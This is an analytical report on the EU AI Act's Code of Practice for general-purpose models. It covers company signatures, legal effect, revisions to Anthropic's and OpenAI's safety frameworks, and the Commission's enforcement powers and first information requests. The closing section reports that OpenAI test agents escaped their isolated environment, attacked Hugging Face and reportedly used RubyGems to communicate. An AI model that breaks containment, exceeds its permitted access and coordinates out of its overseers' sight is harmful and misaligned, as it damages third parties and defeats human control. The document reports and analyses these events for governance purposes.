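EU sources replied that companies were free to decide, but that those that did not sign would have to show how else they met their obligations. The European Commission responds more directly to the complaint about restrictiveness in its questions and answers. It maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have.

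This is legally correct but doesn't fully answer Meta's objection, because signatories agree to a good deal of work that Article 55 does not spell out. The Commission's best reply is that any company taking "assess and mitigate" seriously would need to do something similar anyway.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing was voluntary, although the Commission had made not signing less comfortable. UGGC Avocats, by contrast, found it "regrettable in a way" that the Code was voluntary.

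In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and does not address systemic risk. Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. The signature suggests that Meta objects to the contents of the general-purpose Code rather than to voluntary codes as such.

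xAI took a middle course on 31 July 2025. In a statement quoted by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". As a result, xAI must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

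On systemic risk, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI or Google. By signing, it also committed to the chapter's stop clause. Its draft framework of February 2025 had no equivalent.

### How the Code gets its legal effect

1. Article 55(1) of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. It also binds a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the new version.
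2. Article 55(2) lets these providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.
3. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate for this purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.
4. A signatory can now point to its adherence as evidence that it complies with Article 55. The evidence is not conclusive.
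5. A provider outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The main advantage of signing is how the AI Office treats the company. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission made this advantage more explicit in the final version. The Commission added that it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other providers might receive more requests for information. They may also receive more requests for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

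The guidelines suggest that non-signatories carry out a "gap analysis", which compares their own measures with the Code's. If Heron's developer had not signed, it would go through the chapter measure by measure. Where the chapter calls for outside evaluators, the developer might explain that a separate internal team had tested Heron and why that was just as good. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to justify its measures against the Code's standards. The guidelines aren't legally binding and offer the gap analysis only as an example, but a company that chose another method would have to persuade the AI Office to accept it.

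Depending on the circumstances, the Commission may also reduce a fine because of "commitments implemented in line with a code". A company that signs the Code but does not implement its commitments has no claim to this reduction.

The General FAQ requires the signature of someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive, but lets the provider withdraw at any time. Signing also doesn't commit a company to future versions. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. If the next version had a common cyber threshold, companies that disliked it could decline to sign.

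Article 56(6) lets the Commission make the Code more than a voluntary tool by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity within the Union". In September 2026 the Commission still described the Code as voluntary.

### Whether breaking the Code breaks the law

A signatory that breaks a measure does not break the law by that fact alone. It breaks the law if its conduct also falls short of Article 55. The overlap between the two is large but incomplete, as Heron's developer would find in each of these cases:

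- It sends its framework to the AI Office three weeks late. This breaks Measure 1.4 of the chapter, but Article 55 requires no framework, so the company may still comply with the law if it has managed the risks properly.
- It releases Heron without any adversarial testing. This breaks both the chapter and the law, because Article 55(1) requires such testing by name.
- It runs its own adversarial tests but never looks for an outside evaluator. This breaks the chapter. Whether it breaks the law depends on whether the company's own tests were good enough, since Article 55 doesn't mention outsiders.
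- It follows every measure on paper but sets its cyber tier so high that a dangerous model passes. The Commission could still find that the company had not mitigated the risk.

The third case is probably the most realistic. If the company breaks the measure, it loses the easy way of proving compliance on that point and must defend its own method, much as Meta would have to. It is also likely to attract attention, because the Commission has promised to focus on this kind of lapse. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Code's measures resemble duties with an escape clause, since a signatory can depart from them if it does something equally adequate. The Seoul pledge's stop clause allows no such alternative, but breaking it has no legal consequences.

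Lawyers disagree about how much protection a signatory gets. UGGC Avocats writes that adherence should give companies a "presumption of compliance", and CSET uses a similar phrase. DLA Piper (2025) writes that the Code and the guidelines provide no presumption of conformity, though they are valuable in demonstrating compliance. A presumption would mean that the AI Office had to prove that a company that followed the chapter had still broken Article 55, rather than weighing the company's adherence with the rest of the evidence.

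DLA Piper has the stronger argument. Article 55(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, grants the presumption to companies that comply with harmonised standards but does not extend it to those that follow codes. The Commission makes the same distinction in its guidelines. EU courts ultimately decide what the Act means, but its wording gives them little reason to treat the Code as a standard. The "legal certainty" that the Commission offers signatories is therefore limited. They know what the AI Office will look at first but can't be sure it will be satisfied with what it finds.

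### The year without enforcement powers

From 2 August 2025, any provider that placed a new systemic-risk model on the EU market had to comply with Article 55 and notify the Commission of the model. The Commission could already decide which models counted as systemic-risk, but it could not yet demand information, require access to a model, order a recall or impose a fine. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers until August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

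The duties were legally binding throughout that year, but the Commission promised that if signatories had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing, it would assume good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The General FAQ says only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. Neither document makes the same promise to companies that hadn't signed.

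Some leniency was reasonable, because companies had just over three weeks between the Code's publication and the start of the duties, too little time to build defences against a team of ten professional hackers. The FAQ gives cybersecurity as its example of a measure that takes time. But the promise covered "all commitments", including simpler ones such as sending documents, so for a year even a signatory's clearest lapses were unlikely to have formal consequences if the company cooperated.

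According to the European Commission, the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the supervision "very cooperative", but that doesn't show whether the dialogues made any model safer. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Because it keeps the information it receives confidential, outsiders can check who has signed more easily than whether signatories are following the Code.

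The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members meet at least once a year to discuss how to apply the Code, and they may comment on guidance. The meaning of terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" will depend partly on that guidance, so members have an additional chance to argue for interpretations that suit them. The AI Office limits this advantage by also holding formal public consultations, and it has committed to registering the Taskforce's meetings.

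The AI Office expected its informal dialogues to continue and intensify after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue proves insufficient, according to a document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), considers it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use those powers, and notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have called for strong enforcement.

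### Models already on the market

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. These include o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the strongest models then on sale were exempt for the first two years. The Commission acknowledged that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting even the later date, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For instance, a company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept the records it would now need.

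The exemption matters less as companies retire these models, but there may be disputes about which models it covers. Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 and an improved version, built from the same pre-training run, in March 2026. The Commission's guidelines treat versions from one run as a single model, so the company could argue that the improved version counts as already on the market and has until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could answer that the duties for new models are meant to cover versions with new and dangerous abilities.

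## How company frameworks changed after the Code, August 2025 to December 2026

The Code led companies to write new documents for regulators more than it changed their existing frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a voluntary framework and a separate one that covers the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic's voluntary framework has moved further from the Code. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, citing competition as the main reason.

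In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

### The first revisions

Meta issued version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before Meta refused to sign it. The final Code can hardly have shaped that version. xAI's framework of 20 August is a better test of the Code's influence, because xAI had signed the safety chapter less than three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind followed with version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September.

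The Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with these three documents and with the framework versions that Anthropic and OpenAI then had in force. The table gives its findings on governance.

| Company | Who decides whether to go ahead | Audit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security programme | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
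| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Security controls | Board committee, which can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve response plans | Only as an example of a safeguard | Internal safety council |
| Meta | A leadership team with no named members | None | Unclear |
| xAI | Not defined | None | None |

The Code expects an internal auditor, or someone in a similar role, to check a company's whole risk management system. None of the five frameworks clearly provided for this role. The audits at Anthropic and OpenAI concerned security.

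xAI's signature had little visible effect on this part of its framework. The company tied releases to benchmark scores and said that it might temporarily shut down a system. But it also wrote that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The Future of Life Institute concludes that a bad result might not stop a release. Under Measure 4.2, xAI would have to find the risks acceptable before it went ahead.

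This evidence has limits. A signatory could have sent the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it published, and the Commission had promised signatories a lenient first year. Some entries on Google DeepMind come from version 2.0 of its framework, so they don't show what version 3.0 changed. The comparison also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, which had all signed the Code.

It includes three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and found no public framework from any of them. But Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. The institute found no written policy requiring OpenAI to notify any outside body in that situation.

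### A stricter yardstick

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The scores involve judgment, and they measure which commitments a company has written down, not how good those commitments are or whether the company keeps them.

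Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
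| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governing risk management | 20% | 75% | 55 |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing anything new. The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. The Code is fairly specific about who should own, monitor and audit risks, so it could raise governance scores without new research.

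Weaknesses in other areas are harder to fix. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they tested only for risks they had already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better for improving companies' own risk management than for letting outsiders hold companies to account. The wording matters under California's law, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can hardly violate a framework that says only that it "may consider" a pause.

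### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The policy that earned Anthropic the highest score lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, write in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits this language.

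Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. The difference is much larger for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

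- *The company's plan*: ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's tendencies, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards.
- *The recommendation to the industry*: a strong argument that neither users, including those backed by leading states, nor thieves, malicious employees or the model itself will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

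The recommendation would probably require security that can stop most state-backed thieves. In March 2025, Anthropic had made protection against theft by states a minimum requirement for such a model. Anthropic now wants everyone to provide this protection but won't promise to do so alone.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. Anthropic sets public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them, but says they are not hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the risks of its public models and of some models it uses only internally. The reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also explain how it compared itself with its rivals.

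Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, and that Anthropic does not explain why. Signatories of the Code must assess all these dangers, as well as harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's policy has never covered. A company that followed only version 3.0 would therefore not meet the Code.

Anthropic also raised its research threshold. The old policy required it to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the entry-level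 threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the new version removed a duty that the company might soon have had to meet.

### When competitors' conduct requires a delay

Anthropic still promises to delay the development and deployment of "highly capable" models in certain circumstances. For now, "highly capable" means models that reach the two-years-in-one threshold.

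| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
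| Any other situation | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. It may also cover a race in which every company is careful, because if a rival kept its safeguards secret, Anthropic might lack strong evidence that they were adequate. Anthropic expects that it will often have too little information to be sure which situation applies.

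Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic's policy had made allowances for careless competitors since October 2024, but Williams and Freund explain that the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

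### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic also argues that thresholds are less clear than it had hoped. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It says that even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Other developers have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could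 not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Anthropic's two further reasons are that governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus towards competitiveness, and that no company could achieve alone some of the security its higher levels might require. The research organisation RAND describes its own highest security level, which would stop the most capable state attackers, as not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it considered this contrary to the policy's purpose.

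Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force a costly upgrade or a pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's policy change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could point to the exception for competitors in its earlier policy, but that exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

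Their other concerns are practical. Governments and the public would find it hard to ignore a company pausing, but would pay less attention to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and justifies the release anyway. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promise without copying the Risk Reports. If only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

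Despite these concerns, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

Honesty is a good reason for Anthropic to drop a promise it would not keep, but a firmer commitment may still have been available. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level. Neither would have required Anthropic to fall behind. The larger disagreement is over whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. If it is, a pause by Anthropic alone could do harm. Otherwise, the collective action argument mostly protects the company's position, and every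 other developer can use it too.

### Whether version 3.0 fits the pledge and the Code

Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge has no exception for competitors. If Anthropic trained a highly capable model and could not contain its risks, the pledge would forbid it to continue, even if a rival with poor safeguards were about to release a similar model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require only that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approve the Risk Report if the comparison with rivals played a major part in the decision to continue.

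The new policy therefore no longer carries out paragraph IV. Whether this breaks Anthropic's pledge depends on how the preamble is read. Under the literal reading, Anthropic has complied because it published its reasons at length, but under the narrower reading, it is still required to make the public a promise that its framework no longer includes.

Measure 4.2 of the Code still applies, because Anthropic signed the Code separately and cannot amend it. In the same situation, the measure would require the company to determine that the model's risks were acceptable before proceeding. Anthropic could argue that its own model adds little risk when a rival's is just as dangerous, but that is the weaker reading of the Code.

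The argument would be harder for Anthropic to make because it now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats, which are graver than much of what the Code covers. If Anthropic called such a risk significant in a published Risk Report, the AI Office could ask why the company had judged the same risk acceptable in its Model Report.

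Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports, with redactions, while the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where necessary. Williams and Freund find the contents of the Risk Reports broadly consistent with the reports that the Code requires. This similarity doesn't mean the Code caused them, since Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards from May 2025, two months before the Code came out.

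### Anthropic's revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it responded to readers by stating that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. By version 3.4, it had written that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but this doesn't restore a duty to pause.

Version 3.0 originally required outside experts to review a Risk Report only if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review at any time and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each redaction in a published report. It also narrows internal access to the completely unredacted version, from all staff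 with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The most consequential change may be to the definition of the research threshold. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools doubled it again, keeping the overall pace constant. Under version 3.4, the model behind those tools would not cross the threshold, even though progress would have been half as fast without it. Anthropic's reasons are that the earlier trend might then continue and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But the promises to delay and the automatic outside review both depend on this threshold, so neither would apply to the model.

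Anthropic attributes these revisions to discussion of the policy, closer attention to particular threats, and its own growth. It does not cite the Code or a safety incident as a reason.

### Separate documents for regulators

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it will cover legal requirements beyond the policy's scope in separate documents, so that the policy can focus on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. It says the documents that address the EU's Code and the laws of California and New York include a Frontier Compliance Framework.

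OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026, when it announced that its Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, while a new document applied parts of it to specific legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). The new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one that OpenAI must provide to the AI Office.

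| Provision | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation | The Code |
| A decision every six months on whether to update a Model Report | The Code |
| Exemption from those updates for "similarly safe or safer" models | The Code |
| Severe harm that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | California's law |
| Loss of control that includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them | California's law |
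| Weapons tiers that compare a model's help with the tools of 2021 | The Preparedness Framework |

The Code's influence is clearest on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then restored a version of it because of the Code. So far, OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI falls short of the Code unless its full framework contains one for manipulation.

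California's law also required OpenAI to address smaller disasters. The new document would cover an attack that killed 60 people, which is well below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

OpenAI's rule on stopping is narrower than Measure 4.2. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development and internal use. This implies that it would otherwise withhold approval, but it doesn't commit to halting development. The document covers released models and, only "in some cases", models used internally.

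OpenAI also names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company responsible for complying with the Code, and gives that company's board oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't say that the Irish board can stop a release. On how it makes release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's leadership decides and a committee of the main board can overrule it.

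A company can write a single framework for several laws, and METR revised its model text in November 2025 to cover California's law as well as the Code. But a separate voluntary framework has an advantage for the company. California can fine a developer for violating the framework it publishes under the law, so the developer has a reason to include only what the law requires and put its more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI describes its legal framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". A company that separates the two can still rewrite its voluntary promises, as Anthropic did, while regulators can enforce the more modest legal framework.

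### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how its work fits the EU's rules. The company lists its tests before release, the reports it publishes with new models, its network of outside testers and its work with the American and British AI institutes. OpenAI says it uses its two frameworks to turn principles into decisions about safeguards, security and incidents.

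Most of these practices are older than the Code, and OpenAI says it has followed several of them "for years". That supports the view that the Code mainly describes what the leading companies were already doing. But OpenAI's account doesn't go through the Code measure by measure, so it doesn't show whether the company meets the harder requirements, such as tiers for manipulation or an independent evaluation of each new model.

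OpenAI uses cybersecurity as its example of rules that adapt to new dangers. Since early May it had given European agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to its most advanced cyber models so they could find weaknesses before attackers did. OpenAI doesn't mention that its agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July. OpenAI had written in its legal framework two months earlier that it runs models in isolated environments and restricts their outgoing connections by default.

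## Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Three weeks later it used the mildest of its powers, sending formal questions to more than 30 companies. It can also test a model itself, require a company to withdraw one, or impose a fine, but no steps beyond questions had been reported by early December.

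### The powers, from mildest to most severe

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission might ask Heron's developer for the full record of the model's hundred attempts on the simulated network. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

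If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking any rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules for how this works. The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that the company doesn't learn their questions. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. This may narrow the choice,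 because experienced testers often work with the companies they would be judging. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can then request of a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
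- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission would have to evaluate Heron before it could demand better safeguards. The text sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. On paper, then, a withdrawal is easier to demand than better safeguards, even though it is the harsher measure. In practice, a court would probably expect good evidence for either.

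A company can also offer its own commitments while it discusses a risk with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them legally binding by decision. Signing the Code doesn't make a company's commitments legally binding. If Heron's developer offered to sell the hacking features only to vetted security firms, the Commission could make that promise a legal duty for this one company.

In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on releasing a model, before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power fills a gap in the Code, under which Heron can go on sale the day its Model Report arrives. But Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures, and a company whose release the Commission blocked could ask the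 EU courts whether an implementing regulation can create such a power.

The enforcement powers start only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### What a fine could cost

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to take a requested measure. The maximum fine in every case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

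If Heron's developer had a turnover of €2 billion and released Heron without the adversarial testing that Article 55 explicitly requires, it could be fined up to €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million for the same omission, because the maximum is €15 million when 3% of turnover is less than that.

The Act has no formula for the actual amount. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. If the developer had signed the Code, admitted the omission and tested Heron within two months, the Commission might set the fine at €20 million. Before deciding, it would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice could later cancel, reduce or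 increase the fine.

A maximum fine of €60 million may not deter a company that expects to earn more than that by releasing early. If Heron brought in €10 million a month, the fine would equal six months of sales. A withdrawal would end those sales, so it is probably the greater threat for a successful model.

The Commission has fined large technology companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. For AI models, it has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A formal request for information about the breach restarts that period, although the total can't normally exceed ten years.

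### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Commissioner Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

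Accounts also differ on what the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal dialogues.

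The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, instead used the figure for two subjects together. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that he said the Commission had written to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". On 1 September he described the subjects as mostly safety and copyright.

His count is safer to rely on because it comes from the sender. It also fits Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Code's chairs had expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers, so most recipients were probably not asked about Article 55.

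**Whether companies had to reply.** The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and Regnier also called them simple requests when he declined to name the recipients. Article 75a of the AI Act uses that term for a request that a company is free to ignore. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this article concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model.

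Information requests to model providers under Article 91 are always mandatory. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests would become "mandatory" in August 2026. A model provider that ignored an Article 91 letter because of its title would therefore risk a fine. Any company unsure whether it must reply can check the legal basis, which the letter must state.

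Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later named both in an interview and said the recipients also included several Chinese companies, which she did not identify. The Commission can question a Chinese company that has not signed the Code if the company offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

The Commission had reserved its formal powers for cases where informal dialogue was not enough, so a formal letter makes sense for companies that had stayed away from the dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission, so it probably sent them letters because it still had questions or wanted to be able to penalise misleading answers.

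The summer's security incidents, which the press presented as the reason for the Commission's requests, are probably only part of the explanation. The Commission also wrote to companies with no known incident and asked about copyright, as it might have in any routine check at the start of enforcement.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October and that the requests did not themselves establish a breach. On 6 November Virkkunen disclosed further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December no fine, finding of breach, interim measure or recall had been reported. A fine within four months would have been surprisingly fast, because findings and a hearing must come first. The Commission could also have opened proceedings without announcing it, since the procedural rules don't require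 an announcement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI has signed the Code, so the Code's reporting deadlines apply if this was a serious incident involving a model that the AI Act covers. The closest category is a serious cybersecurity breach, and an attack by the models themselves on another company's live platform fits it well. The first report of such a breach is due within five days, which was 25 July counting from 20 July. The two-day deadline is for critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face hardly qualifies.

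OpenAI could object that the models were still in testing, since providers' duties begin when a model goes on the market and the Act excludes testing before release. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved. The objection is weak if either was already on sale in the EU. It is also weak if either shared a pre-training run with a model on sale there, because the Commission would count the two as one model. The objection is stronger if both were entirely new, although Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. etailment reports that the Commission declined to discuss which versions were involved or whether they were available in the EU.

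Herbosch, who considers the incident reportable, therefore has the better argument if at least one of the models was on the market. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report. Regnier said on 1 September that the Commission was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, but gave no details. A Commission spokesperson has confirmed, however, that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, in which its agents reportedly used the developer platform to communicate before the Hugging Face attack.

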